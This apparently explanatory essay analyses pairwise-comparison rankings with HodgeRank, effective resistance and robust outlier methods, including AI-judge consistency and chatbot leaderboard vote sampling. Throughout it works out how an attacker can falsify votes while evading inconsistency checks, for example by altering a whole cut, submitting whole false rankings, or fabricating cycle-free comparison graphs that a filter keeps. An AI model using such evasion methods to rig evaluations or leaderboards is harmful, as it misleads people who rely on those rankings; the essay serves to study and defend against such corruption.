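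Triangles split the remainder further. The curl of a flow on a triangle is the sum of its values around the three sides, $X_{ij}+X_{jk}+X_{ki}$. Score differences always have zero curl. The curl part of the data is the portion of the remainder that circulating currents around triangles can produce. To find it, one assigns a current to each triangle and chooses the currents by least squares. Whatever is left is the harmonic part. It circulates too, but its curl is zero on every triangle, so its contradictions appear only around longer cycles. The three parts are orthogonal, so

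$$\sum w_{ij}m_{ij}^2=\sum w_{ij}g_{ij}^2+\sum w_{ij}c_{ij}^2+\sum w_{ij}h_{ij}^2,$$

where $c$ is the curl part and $h$ the harmonic part.

The first section's three-item graph had 10 votes on A–B, 10 on B–C and 20 on A–C, with a margin of 0.2 on each pair. The fitted gaps are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.24, leaving remainders of 0.08, 0.08 and −0.04. Multiplying each remainder by its votes gives a flow of 0.8 around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. The vote-weighted sum of squared margins is 1.6, of which 1.44 is gradient and 0.16 is curl, so 10% of the variation in these margins is inconsistent.

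Computing the scores requires solving a linear system with one unknown per item. Separating the curl and harmonic parts requires a second system with one unknown per triangle, and 100 fully compared items have 161,700 triangles. An organiser who only wants the total inconsistency can skip the second system, since the remainder is available once the scores are computed.

### How much of one altered pair stays hidden

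Suppose an attacker changes the margin on the pair (u, v) by $\delta$ and leaves everything else alone. The change is itself a flow, of size $w_{uv}\delta^2$, and the decomposition is linear, so we can split the change separately from the honest data. The scores move by $w_{uv}\delta\,L^+(e_u-e_v)$. The size of the resulting gradient flow is

$$w_{uv}^2\delta^2\,(e_u-e_v)^\top L^+LL^+(e_u-e_v)=w_{uv}^2\delta^2R(u,v)=\ell_{uv}\cdot w_{uv}\delta^2.$$

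The pair's leverage $\ell_{uv}$ is thus the share of the squared error that enters the scores without causing any inconsistency. The remaining share, $1-\ell_{uv}$, appears as curl, harmonic flow or both. In the all-pairs attack, the C–D margin changed by 1.2, so the squared error was 1.44 per vote on the pair. The leverage was 1/3, so 0.48 of this error entered the scores and 0.96 appeared as inconsistency.

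The graph around the altered pair determines where the visible share of the corruption appears. In this table, every pair in a graph has the same number of votes, and the attacker alters one pair.

| Altered pair | Hidden in the scores | Curl | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a triangle | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Side of a square | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Side of a square with one diagonal | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
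| Any pair of six fully compared items | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bridge in any graph | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a triangle, raising A's margin over B by 0.9 widens the fitted gap between them by 0.6 and leaves a residual of 0.3 on each of the three sides, so the residuals can't be used to identify which comparison was altered.

In a square A–B–C–D with no diagonals, raising A's margin over B by 0.8 widens their fitted gap by 0.6 and leaves a residual of size 0.2 on each of the four sides. The square has no triangles, so checking triangles for contradictions would miss the corruption. In a single cycle of $k$ pairs, the fitted scores absorb and hide $(k-1)/k$ of the corruption, so longer cycles hide more. Adding the comparison A–C splits the square into two triangles. This removes the harmonic part, which is the inconsistency that triangles don't reveal, and raises the visible share of the corruption from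 1/4 to 3/8.

A bridge belongs to no cycle, so its margin has nothing to contradict.

Checking only who won each pair can also miss contradictions that the margins reveal. After the all-pairs attack, the majority results fit the order A, B, D, C, E, F perfectly, so a test that counts sets of three items that beat one another in a circle finds no inconsistency. The margins are still inconsistent, because D beats C by much more than their results against the other items imply.

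Uncorrupted data usually contain some inconsistency, and a false margin can cancel part of it. If the altered pair had a remainder of $r$ beforehand, total inconsistency changes by $w_{uv}\big(2\delta r+(1-\ell_{uv})\delta^2\big)$. This is negative when $\delta$ has the opposite sign to $r$ and is smaller in size than $2|r|/(1-\ell_{uv})$. With a leverage of 1/3 and a remainder of 0.1, an attacker can shift the margin by anything less than 0.3 in that direction and still reduce total inconsistency. The fitted gap then moves by less than 0.1.

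### Hiding a corruption completely takes a whole cut

The first section showed that, in data without noise, a corruption that causes no contradiction must alter every pair in at least one cut. In noisy data, the same is true of a corruption that leaves every remainder unchanged, because its changes to the margins must themselves be score differences, and the earlier argument applies to those changes.

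Altering part of a cut gives an intermediate result. Take $n$ fully compared items with equal votes, and let the attacker raise A's margin by $\delta$ against $k$ of its $n-1$ opponents. Adding up the squares shows that the hidden share is $(k+1)/n$, and the inconsistency per vote on a pair is

$$\frac{k\,(n-1-k)}{n}\,\delta^2.$$

For six items, altering one, two, three, four or five of A's pairs produces inconsistency of 0.67, 1, 1, 0.67 and 0 times $\delta^2$, respectively. The figures are symmetric because altering four pairs produces the same remainders, with the signs reversed, as altering only the fifth. Once an attacker has altered more than half of an item's pairs, altering more of them makes the data look more consistent. With three pairs altered, the true score is unrecoverable under the cut-majority theorem, but a third of the squared error still shows up as inconsistency.

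### Disagreement within a pair

The margins don't show how much voters disagreed on a single pair. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) extends the decomposition to individual votes. It adds one part for disagreement among people who judged the same pair and another for position bias, the advantage an item may gain from being shown first.

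When an attacker flips one of the $w$ votes on a pair, a share $\ell/w$ of the squared change enters the scores, $(1-\ell)/w$ appears in cycles, and $1-1/w$ appears as disagreement within the pair. On a bridge with ten votes, nine-tenths of the squared change from a single flip therefore appears as disagreement. This disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, because honest voters disagree too and tampering can even reduce it. For a pair with margin $m$, the disagreement is $w(1-m^2)$. On the bridge between the two groups, it was 9.6 for the honest 6–4 record and fell to zero when the attacker rewrote six votes to make the record 0–10.

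### When the harmonic part vanishes

Jiang and colleagues prove that the harmonic part is always zero if triangles fill every cycle in the graph, as in the square with a diagonal. Comparisons that are consistent on every triangle are then consistent across the whole graph. Triangles fill every cycle in complete graphs, and usually in dense ones. Jiang and colleagues note that the comparison graph of the Netflix film ratings is missing fewer than 0.22% of the possible pairs of films, although more than 99% of the ratings are missing.

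A sparse graph can be connected and still have unfilled cycles. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu and colleagues report that a random graph on $n$ items needs on the order of $n\log n$ pairs to be connected but about $n^{3/2}$ to be free of unfilled cycles. The second threshold is higher because the number of independent cycles in a connected graph is the number of pairs minus $n-1$, and filling them takes at least that many triangles. With 10,000 items, a random graph has that many triangles at about 170 opponents per item, but it is connected at roughly 10. Jiang and colleagues state a theorem that unfilled cycles disappear once each item has more than a handful of opponents, but a graph that sparse has too few triangles to fill its cycles.

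Unfilled cycles also help an attacker who can delete comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by a margin of 1. Least squares gives all four items the same score, and the margins are entirely harmonic. If the attacker deletes the D–A comparison, A finishes three points ahead of D, and the remaining data are consistent. Deleting A–B, B–C or C–D instead would put B, C or D on top, respectively.

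### Outliers as a sparse source of inconsistency

The remainder is spread over many pairs even when only one is false. Robust HodgeRank, the method from *Robust Statistical Ranking* in which Xu and colleagues give every vote its own correction term, looks for a small set of false votes that could have produced it. The method has two steps:

1. Find corrections whose circulating part comes close to the circulating part of the data, with the penalty $\lambda\sum|\gamma|$, where $\gamma$ is the correction to one vote.
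2. Subtract the corrections from the votes and compute least-squares scores from the result.

As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, the order in which corrections become nonzero ranks the votes from most to least suspicious. The first step uses only the circulating part, so it cannot detect the part of a false vote that has entered the scores. If each pair has only one vote, a false vote on a bridge has no circulating part, and its correction stays at zero for every $\lambda$.

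The theory requires that the circulating parts of the outliers be linearly independent, that honest votes not resemble them too closely, and that the outliers be large compared with the noise. For a single false comparison on a graph with one vote per pair, the second condition is that the remainder it leaves on its own pair, $1-\ell$, exceeds the remainder it leaves on any other pair. This fails in a triangle, where the two remainders are equal, and holds for six items with every pair compared, where they are 2/3 and at most 1/6. It also fails when the false comparison's pair and one other pair together form a cut, because every cycle through one also passes through the other.

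If the first two conditions hold and $\lambda$ is chosen suitably, the method flags no honest vote with probability at least $1-2/m$, where $m$ is the number of votes. If the outliers are also large enough, it flags all of them. If honest votes can look like the outliers, the method wrongly flags at least one honest vote more than half the time. Xu and colleagues argue that large random graphs easily satisfy the second condition because leverages shrink towards zero and a false vote's remainder stays mostly on that vote.

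In their main simulation, 16 items had a random true order, every honest vote followed it, and a random subset of votes was reversed. They measured the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen false vote as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With 1,000 votes, this chance was 0.999 when 5% were false, 0.98 at 30% and 0.90 at 40%. At 50% it was 0.50, no better than guessing. With 5,000 votes, it was still 0.93 when 45% were false. The setup favored the method because honest voters never made mistakes and because 1,000 votes on 16 items come to about eight per possible pair, so false votes usually disagreed with the majority on their pair.

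A larger test reconstructed a 29,322-pixel image from 346,737 brightness differences between nearby pixels, a tenth of which had large random errors. Plain least squares had a mean squared error of 1.66%, compared with 0.17% for a faster variant of the robust method.

The method helps much less against a coordinated attack on a thin link. For votes of +1 and −1, Xu and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ to 1, which flags every vote against the fitted order and hardly any others. If C honestly beat D 6–4 on the bridge and an attacker flips three of C's wins, the record becomes 3–7. The fitted scores then put D ahead, so the method flags C's three remaining wins, which are honest, and keeps the three false votes.

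### Honest preferences can be cyclic

Honest votes can produce the same inconsistency as corrupted ones. If three voters honestly rank three items in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1, and the margins are pure curl. The same totals would result if A had honestly led B 2–1, B had led C 2–1 and A had led C 3–0, and an attacker had flipped two of the A–C votes.

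The real-data experiments of Xu and colleagues show that outliers are often just surprising results, since nobody suggests that any of the results described here were false. Applied to the 1,230 games of the 2010–11 NBA season, the method flagged thirteen results as outliers, including a 98–79 win by the Bucks over the much stronger Lakers. Four of the thirteen were heavy defeats for the Hawks, and removing the outliers raised the Hawks from 18th to 15th. In a year of men's tennis, the top eight outliers were all wins by lower-ranked players, including Nikolay Davydenko's over Rafael Nadal.

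People also disagree because they judge by different standards. In a test of image quality, 7 of 11 raters preferred a picture with blocky patches in the background to one with a blurred subject. After removing outliers, the robust method ranked the blurred picture higher. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to compare the two under controlled conditions, and 80% preferred the blurred one. The method had used each picture's comparisons with other images to correct a small, misleading direct sample. This is only one pair, though, and the original majority may have looked at a different part of the picture.

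Small contradictions tend to involve closely matched items. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings and found only two triangles whose inconsistency outweighed a score gap. Both contained *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose scores differed by about 0.004, while the best and worst films were 0.39 apart. Three ways of turning the ratings into margins disagreed on which was better. The curl correctly indicated that the order of these two films was unreliable, although nobody had tampered with the ratings.

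AI judges, which now supply many of the comparisons between language models, also make circular judgments. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which of two households seeking housing help was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients doctors should see first. They counted circular triples, in which the judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and converted the count into a consistency score that is 1 when there are no circular triples and 0 when there are as many as possible. The scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, meaning that about 5% to 2% of all triples were circular. Coin flips would make about a quarter of them circular.

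Under the Bradley-Terry model, circular triples come from random errors between closely matched items. If items are evenly spaced in score, the share of circular triples should fall roughly as $1/n^2$ as items are added, because most triples contain items that are far apart. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share stayed about the same as they added items. Their judges were therefore inconsistent in a way the model does not describe, even with no attacker. The judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and other studies that the paper reviews find more cycles in weaker judges.

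*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for cycles in a reward model, a neural network trained on preference data to score answers to a prompt. The model gives each answer a score and a vector, then compares two answers by adding a cyclic term, computed from their vectors, to the difference in their scores. This improved accuracy by 1.23% with one small base model on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark. The benchmark does not measure how cyclic human judgments are, so the gain could reflect real cycles in preferences or simply a more flexible model. A model with a cyclic term can also fit a false preference that would otherwise stand out as a misfit.

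### Comparing inconsistency with a baseline

An organiser can reply that contradictions are suspicious only when there are more of them than honest data would contain. Some honest data contains none. Jiang and colleagues converted the exchange rates among seven currencies to logarithms and found no curl beyond rounding error, because any contradiction would let traders profit by exchanging money in a circle. If someone falsified one of those 21 rates, 5/7 of the squared error would show up as inconsistency, and the other rates would add only rounding error to obscure it.

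Votes contain random error, so their honest level is above zero. If each honest pair has an expected margin $\mu$ that scores can fit exactly, chance alone produces an average inconsistency of

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\ell_{ij})(1-\mu_{ij}^2),$$

which does not depend on the number of votes. In the all-pairs design this is 7.2. The attack on C–D raises it to about 16 when each pair has 10 votes, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If each pair has 100 votes and the attacker again makes the C–D record unanimous, the figure is about 103, which chance cannot explain.

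More votes also magnify honest departures from the scores. Suppose C and D are closely matched, but voters honestly favour C by 0.2 more than the scores imply. With 100 votes per pair, this adds 2.7 to the inconsistency, which is easy to miss, but with 10,000 it adds 267. A test that allows only for chance would therefore flag almost any large collection of honest votes.

Past data from the same judges make a better baseline. In the emergency-patient task of Pokharel and colleagues, each model's consistency score differed by less than 0.004 between two runs, so a much larger change would deserve attention. The three models scored 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90 on the same patients, so switching to another judge could look like tampering. The baseline also has to come from uncorrupted data. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measure cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent,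 and such a bias would also be present in the baseline.

In the three-voter example, knowing who cast each vote shows that each voter has a consistent order and that the contradiction arises only when their votes are combined. If an attacker flips votes at random, some individual voters will probably contradict themselves. An attacker can avoid this by submitting whole false rankings.

### Filtering out inconsistent comparisons

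An organiser can discard the data with the most contradictions without looking for an attacker. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) do this for language models in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They took 80 questions from a standard benchmark, had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each, and asked an AI judge to compare the answers of 20 models in pairs. Each of the 400 prompts gives a complete comparison graph with 190 pairs. For each of eight subjects, they kept the 25 graphs out of 50 with the fewest inconsistent cycles of three or four models, and computed Bradley-Terry scores from random subsets of 20 of these graphs.

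They compared the resulting order with the public Arena leaderboard, using a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056, equivalent to a rise in rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.89. With a smaller open judge, the average distance fell from 0.083 to 0.070. Filtering reduced the distance in five of the eight subjects for each judge. With GPT-5, it increased the distance in the humanities from 0.044 to 0.061. Much of the average improvement came from questions about extracting information, where the distance fell from 0.099 to 0.049.

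This suggests that prompts with many cycles carry less information about which model people prefer. Filtering out those prompts does not defend against deliberate corruption, which the experiment did not include. If an attacker fabricated 5 of the 50 graphs for a subject, all agreeing perfectly with a false ranking, none of the five would contain a cycle. The filter would keep all five among its 25, doubling the attacker's share of the data from 10% to 20%.

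## Star-shaped and other sparse designs compared with dense ones

In a star-shaped design, every item meets one central item, the hub, and the other items (the leaves) never meet each other. The graph has no cycles, so every compared pair is a bridge, and a false margin enters the scores in full without contradicting any other comparison. However, Shah and colleagues prove that when errors are only random, the star's worst-case error is within a constant factor of the smallest that any design achieves.

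The hub's share of the votes explains most of that constant. Every vote in a star compares the hub with a leaf, so a leaf gets about half the votes it would get if the organiser spread them evenly over all pairs. With $N$ votes on $n$ items, the star's ordinary spectral gap is $N/(n-1)$, exactly half the largest possible gap.

### Six items and 60 votes

Suppose one organiser puts 12 votes on each of a star's five pairs, and another puts 4 on each of the 15 pairs of a complete graph. In this table, an item that moves by 2 goes from unanimous defeat to unanimous victory. Smaller moves require proportionally fewer flips.

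| | Star | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any gap from one flipped vote | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Change in a compared pair's gap when the attacker reverses all its votes | 2 | 2/3 |
| Flips to move one leaf by 2 against everyone else | 12 | 20 |
| Flips to move the hub by 2 against everyone else | 60 | 20 |
| Flips to move three leaves by 2 against the other three items | 36 | 36 |
| Corrupted pairs that can make the true scores unrecoverable | 1 | 3 |
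| Share of one altered pair's squared error that shows as inconsistency | 0 | 2/3 |

The first row follows from Foster's theorem, by which the leverages add up to $n-1$. The average resistance behind a vote is therefore $(n-1)/N$ in every connected design, and flipping a vote moves its own pair's gap by $2(n-1)/N$ on average. That average shift is 1/6 here, and in these two designs flipping any single vote moves the gap by exactly that amount.

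In the star, each flip moves a leaf by 1/6 relative to all five other items. In the complete graph, a flip moves an item by 1/6 relative to one opponent and by 1/12 relative to the other four, so shifting it equally relative to all five takes 20 flips instead of 12. With more items, the ratio of these two counts approaches 2 but never exceeds it. Moving the hub takes three times as many flips in the star as in the complete graph.

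The star is therefore at most about twice as easy to attack as the complete graph when attacks are measured by the number of corrupted votes, but much easier when they are measured by the number of corrupted pairs. An attacker who controls the whole result of one pair in the star can move that pair's leaf to any position in the ranking, and no ranking method can correct this. In the complete graph, a method that minimises absolute errors would be unaffected by one or two false pairs, provided the honest margins fit the scores.

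That protection is weaker against an attacker who can choose which votes to corrupt. Suppose all 15 pairs stand at 2–2 and an attacker flips two votes in A's favour against each of B, C and D. Three of A's five pairs now give the same false score, so the absolute-error method puts A ahead of everyone by 1. In the star, six flips on one spoke would give a leaf the same lead. Least squares on the complete graph gives A a smaller lead, 0.67 over B, C and D and 0.5 over the other two. The absolute-error method does worse than least squares once the attacker has corrupted a majority of an item's pairs.

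### Chains and joined stars

Other sparse designs fail in different ways, as a slightly larger example shows. Each design below has eight items and 84 votes, spread evenly over the pairs it compares. In the cube, each item sits at a corner and is compared with its three neighbours. In the joined stars, each of two hubs is compared with its own three leaves and with the other hub. The two-anchor design compares each of six items with both anchors and makes no other comparisons.

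| Design | Votes per pair | Average resistance | Flips to move one item by 2 | Flips to move half the items by 2 | Corrupted pairs that can hide true scores | Visible share of one altered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 12 | 0.146 | 12 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain | 12 | 0.250 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Joined stars | 12 | 0.173 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Two anchors | 7 | 0.114 | 14 | 42 | 1 | 5/12 |
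| Cube | 7 | 0.099 | 21 | 28 | 2 | 5/12 |
| All pairs | 3 | 0.083 | 21 | 48 | 4 | 3/4 |

The columns for flips give the cost for the cheapest item and the cheapest split into halves.

A chain compares as many pairs as a star, and a flipped vote moves a gap by the same 1/6. But a flip on the chain's middle link moves 16 gaps, while a flip on a spoke of the star moves 7. Shifting half the ranking takes 12 flips on that middle link, compared with 48 in the star, as many as in the complete graph. Random error also accumulates along the chain, where the resistance between the two ends is seven times that between neighbours. Shah and colleagues put the worst-case error of a chain between order $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$, compared with $n^2/N$ for a star. A cycle has the same bounds as a chain.

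Joining two stars at their centres adds little random error but makes the ranking easier to corrupt. Earlier bounds on the random error, based on the spectral gap, grew like $\sqrt n$ for a single star and $n^{1.5}$ for two joined stars. Hendrickx and colleagues show that the error in both designs stays bounded as items are added, because no two items are more than three steps apart. In the table, joining two stars raises the average resistance by less than a fifth compared with a single star, but moving half the items takes only a quarter as much corruption. An organiser who picks a design by its average resistance alone could easily miss this vulnerability.

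### Two anchors

With two anchors, P and Q, each remaining item provides a separate estimate of the gap between the anchors. If P beats A by 0.4 and A beats Q by 0.1, the estimate from A is that P is ahead of Q by 0.5. The data in this design are inconsistent only when these estimates disagree. No three items are all compared with one another, so any inconsistency is entirely harmonic and a check of triangles would miss it.

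Suppose the eight items had consistent margins and an attacker raises P's margin over A by 1.2. The fitted gap between P and A widens by 0.7, leaving remainders of 0.5 on P–A and A–Q and 0.1 on each of the other ten pairs. The organiser can see that something is wrong with A's results, but not whether the false comparison is with P or Q. If the attacker alters both margins over A by the same amount, A's fitted score changes but the remainders do not.

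If the organiser also compared P with Q, a triangle check would reveal a conflict between A's two results, but not which one to believe. Comparing A with a third anchor would show which, since two honest results outnumber a false one.

Extra anchors help less against random error. If $h$ anchors are each compared with all the other items, and the votes are spread evenly, the resistance between two non-anchors is $2(n-h)/N$. For a star it is $2(n-1)/N$, so with 100 items a second anchor lowers it by about 1%. The reduction becomes large only when anchors make up a substantial part of the list. When half the items are anchors, the resistance is close to the complete graph's.

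Yang and Ma simulated a graph of that kind, with 64 items in two groups of 32 and comparisons only between groups. They also simulated four groups of 16 and a complete graph. With the same number of votes per pair, the error of maximum likelihood differed across the three graphs but fell on one curve when plotted against the ordinary gap. The two-group design uses 1,024 pairs and the complete graph 2,016. If both had the same total number of votes, their gaps would differ by less than 2%, so the missing triangles would barely reduce accuracy.

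An organiser who wants to use inconsistency as a warning sign needs a separate threshold for each design. Saaty's traditional rule in decision analysis accepts a set of comparisons if its inconsistency is at most 10% of the average for randomly filled-in comparisons. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) finds that this random average depends on which pairs are compared, even when the numbers of items and missing pairs are the same. The 10% rule therefore accepts different shares of random data in different designs. The paper's full calculations cover at most five items.

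### Random and regular designs

An expander is a sparse graph without bottlenecks, meaning that any group of up to half the items has a number of outside links at least proportional to its size. Shah and colleagues prove that expanders with a fixed number of opponents per item are optimal up to constants, as is the complete graph. They recommend expanders for small budgets because comparing every pair even once takes $n(n-1)/2$ votes.

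Choosing opponents at random, with the same number for each item, usually produces an expander. Johnson and Walters (2022), in *Optimal Resistor Networks*, estimate the average resistance of such a graph by treating the surroundings of each item as a branching tree. If every item has $d$ opponents and each pair has one vote, the estimate is

$$\frac{2(d-1)}{d(d-2)}.$$

Spreading the same votes over all pairs would give a variance of about $2/d$, so the sparse design's variance is higher by a factor of $(d-1)/(d-2)$. That factor is 2 with three opponents per item, the same as for a large star, and 1.125 with ten. With 1,000 items and ten opponents each, an organiser can compare 5,000 pairs instead of all 499,500, and the variance rises by about an eighth.

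In a random graph where each of 1,000 items is compared with 10 others, an attacker can hide one item's true score by corrupting five pairs, instead of the 500 needed when every pair is compared. With the same total number of votes, though, each of those five pairs holds about 100 times as many, so an attacker who pays by the vote spends about the same. About 80% of the squared error on an altered pair shows up as inconsistency. Nearly all of that is harmonic, meaning it appears around cycles longer than triangles, because the graph has 4,001 independent cycles but only about 120 triangles on average.

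If the number of opponents is also random, some items get very few. In a random graph where 1,000 items have ten opponents on average, about three will have two or fewer, and one corrupted pair is enough to make the true score of any of those impossible to recover. Giving every item exactly ten opponents avoids this without adding comparisons.

Yang and Ma tested the effect of bottlenecks using real votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They compared two designs that gave each of the 30 models with the most comparisons the same number of votes. Both designs started from a random graph with ten opponents per model. One then added votes within fixed groups of three models, and the other added votes between randomly matched models.

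At 1,650 votes, the median ordinary gap was 8.0 for the grouped design and 95.0 for the random one, out of a maximum of 114. Over 200 trials, the random design gave scores closer to those from a held-out fifth of the votes, with both maximum likelihood and rank centrality. The experiment did not include an attack, but a group of three models in the grouped design has few links to the rest, so an attacker would need fewer flips to move the whole group than in the random design.

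### What design studies advise

Statisticians studied the same problem in experiments that compare treatments two at a time. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) reviews their results. With one fewer comparison than items, the graph must be a tree, and the star has the lowest average variance of all trees.

With one extra comparison, the best design for up to eight items is a cycle. For nine to eleven items, it is a square with all the remaining items attached to one corner. At twelve items, this design ties with a triangle that has the remaining items attached in the same way, and from thirteen the triangle design is best.

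For 20 items and 20 votes, the average resistance is 3.5 for the cycle and 1.8 for the triangle with leaves. The triangle with leaves is therefore better against random error, even though it has 17 bridges and the cycle has none. Avoiding bridges helps little against corruption here, because one corrupted pair in a cycle can still make the scores unrecoverable, and only a twentieth of its squared error would show in the residuals.

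Johnson and Walters calculate that star-like graphs have lower average resistance than regular ones when there are fewer than three votes per item on average, and higher when there are more. At exactly three, both have an average resistance of 4/3 when there are many items, but a better graph exists, with less than 1.291. Above three, an organiser who cares about random error has no general reason to prefer a star, whose average resistance approaches twice that of an even design as votes become plentiful.

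*Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (2012) adds comparisons one at a time to build a graph with a large ordinary gap. For American college football, the schedule chosen this way also performed well on average variance. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek studied how to choose a fixed number of pairs and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the best patterns give all items equal or nearly equal numbers of opponents and keep any two items only a few steps apart. An experiment with human participants supported these patterns.

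The evidence for stars also depends heavily on the assumption that margins measure score differences. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. In one of their models, the better item wins with the same probability no matter how much better it is. If the hub is the best item, every leaf loses to it equally often, so the leaves cannot be ordered even with unlimited votes. The paper also proves that chains and designs with a few anchors have a similar problem when items can occupy any position in the graph.

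Assigning items to positions in the graph at random helps designs in which most items have many opponents. The error then depends on the average of $1/\sqrt{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the number of opponents of item $i$. Even two complete groups with no link between them can work, because an item's win rate against a random half of the items indicates its place in the full ranking. Stars, chains and cycles still fail, since most or all of their items have only one or two opponents.

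*Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model* (Alsan, Prasad and Tan, 2017) ranks trees in the opposite order. It assumes a known distribution of item strengths and derives lower limits on the error of any method. Among trees, the chain has the lowest limit and the star the highest. But the main limit depends only on how many votes each item receives, so it is the same for a cycle and a complete graph with equal votes per item, and it does not account for the error that accumulates along a chain. A second limit, computed numerically, gave the same order of trees for 10 and 100 items. Neither result shows that any method reaches the chain's limit, and the exact variance of least squares, given by the resistances above, is lower for the star than for the chain.

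### When a hub is still the right choice

A star-shaped design makes sense when votes are so scarce that each item can have only one or two. It also suits a list that keeps growing, because comparing a new item with an established one does not change the estimated gaps among the old items. If the hub is only a reference point and its own rank does not matter, a judge who favours it by the same margin against every leaf does no harm, because this moves the hub without changing the order of the leaves.

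A pure star uses votes inefficiently when they are plentiful, even if the goal is only to measure items against the hub. Johnson and Walters prove that, with many items, the lowest possible average resistance between an item and a hub is half the lowest possible average between two items. With 1,000 items, a separate hub and 10,000 votes, a star puts ten votes on each item, and each item's resistance to the hub is 0.1. If the hub instead gets one vote with each item and the other 9,000 are spread randomly and evenly among the items, the resistance falls to about 0.06. This is because each item takes part in 19 votes instead of 10, and the hub's 1,000 votes connect it well to the whole network.

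The hub's strength also matters under the Bradley-Terry model, because comparisons between unevenly matched items have lower conductance. If the hub beats every leaf 90% of the time, all resistances are 2.8 times as high as they would be with even matches. A hub from the middle of the ranking is usually better, unless the purpose is to find the best item.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's ALEC procedure builds a star around whichever item currently leads. It starts from a small connected set of comparisons. After each answer, it ranks the items again and compares the leader with the highest-ranked item not yet compared with it. It rarely needs to compare clearly inferior items with each other. In simulations with a cap of $2n$ additional comparisons, a rule that stops once a loss above 5% is unlikely avoided 11% to 36% of them. At most 9.5% of the runs it stopped had a loss above 5%, against a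 target of 10%.

ALEC asks about each pair only once, so while the graph is a tree, the error can't be estimated from the answers, and the procedure has to assume an error level in advance. Its guarantees also assume honest noise. A false answer can put the wrong item in the lead, but the procedure then compares that item with its rivals, so honest answers can still correct the mistake.

Picking the best of several responses and pairing it with each of the rest produces the same star, with the winner as the hub.

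## What real rankings show about graph structure and fragility

Most real comparison graphs are not planned. A website shows some clips more often than others, tennis players meet only if their careers overlap, and a chatbot leaderboard keeps adding and dropping models. Thin links can make a ranking fragile, but so can scores that lie close together. The minimum number of votes an attacker needs to reverse the order of two items is proportional to the gap between their scores divided by the effective resistance between them.

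### Thin links in real data

Agarwal and colleagues had to avoid the collections of animated GIFs and YouTube videos in their tests. The comparison graphs of both collections contain cuts that fail the cut-majority condition after an attacker corrupts a single pair, so at most two pairs cross each of those cuts.

Fang and colleagues list 2.7 million comparisons among 6,200 images in the GIF data and 1.13 million among 21,200 videos in the YouTube data. Each GIF has about 870 comparisons on average and each video about 107, but the least compared items may have far fewer. A single GIF compared with only one or two others is enough to create such a cut, and in that case the attacker can hide only that GIF's true score. A two-pair cut through the middle of the data would be far worse, and the finding of Agarwal and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these cases.

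Fang and colleagues measured normalized spectral gaps after removing rarely compared items, so every remaining item in the real data had more than 30 comparisons. The remaining weak connections are between larger groups of items. The last column of this table comes from the earlier bound on resistance in terms of the normalized gap $\mu$. It shows how many times larger the resistance between two items with given vote totals could be than in a very well-connected graph.

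| Graph | Items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | Normalized gap | Largest possible resistance, relative to a well-connected graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's professional tennis | 1,103 | 125,137 | 227 | 0.053 | 19 |
| Students and algebra questions | 886 | 676,699 | 1,528 | 0.359 | 2.8 |
| Fights among vervet monkeys | 52 | 10,148 | 390 | 0.532 | 1.9 |
| Simulated random graph | 1,000 | 16,481 | 33 | 0.665 | 1.5 |

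The tennis graph has seven times as many comparisons per item as the random graph, yet its spectral gap is about 12 times smaller. Fang and colleagues describe the tennis network as clustered in time, since a player of the 1980s never met a player of the 2020s. By Cheeger's inequality, some group of players played between 3% and 33% of their matches against players outside it. If the groups are eras, a ranking that compares old champions with recent ones depends on the players whose careers overlapped with both. An attacker could promote one era by falsifying only those players' matches, without changing the rankings within each era.

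Fang and colleagues also report the largest vote total of any item divided by the ordinary gap. This ratio is 3.4 for the random graph, 18 for the monkeys and 157 for tennis, but 326 for the algebra data, where some items have far more comparisons than others. The algebra graph is therefore the weakest by this ratio, while tennis is the weakest by the normalized gap. The algebra graph is also bipartite, because students are compared only with questions, so it has no triangles and any inconsistency in it is harmonic. Fang and colleagues computed these figures to explain why some fitting algorithms converge slowly, and did not test corrupted data.

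### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards have few items and many votes. Fang and colleagues list a 2025 Chatbot Arena dataset with 136,000 comparisons of 53 models, or an average of about 5,100 per model and 99 per possible pair. They don't give its spectral gap, but a graph with these averages can have a thin cut only if the votes are very unevenly distributed.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how unevenly comparisons were distributed among models on Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, as they disclose. They combined records of 2 million comparisons of 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also found that, from January to March 2025,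 models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. In December 2024, the leaderboard's organisers had committed to a consistent sampling rate.

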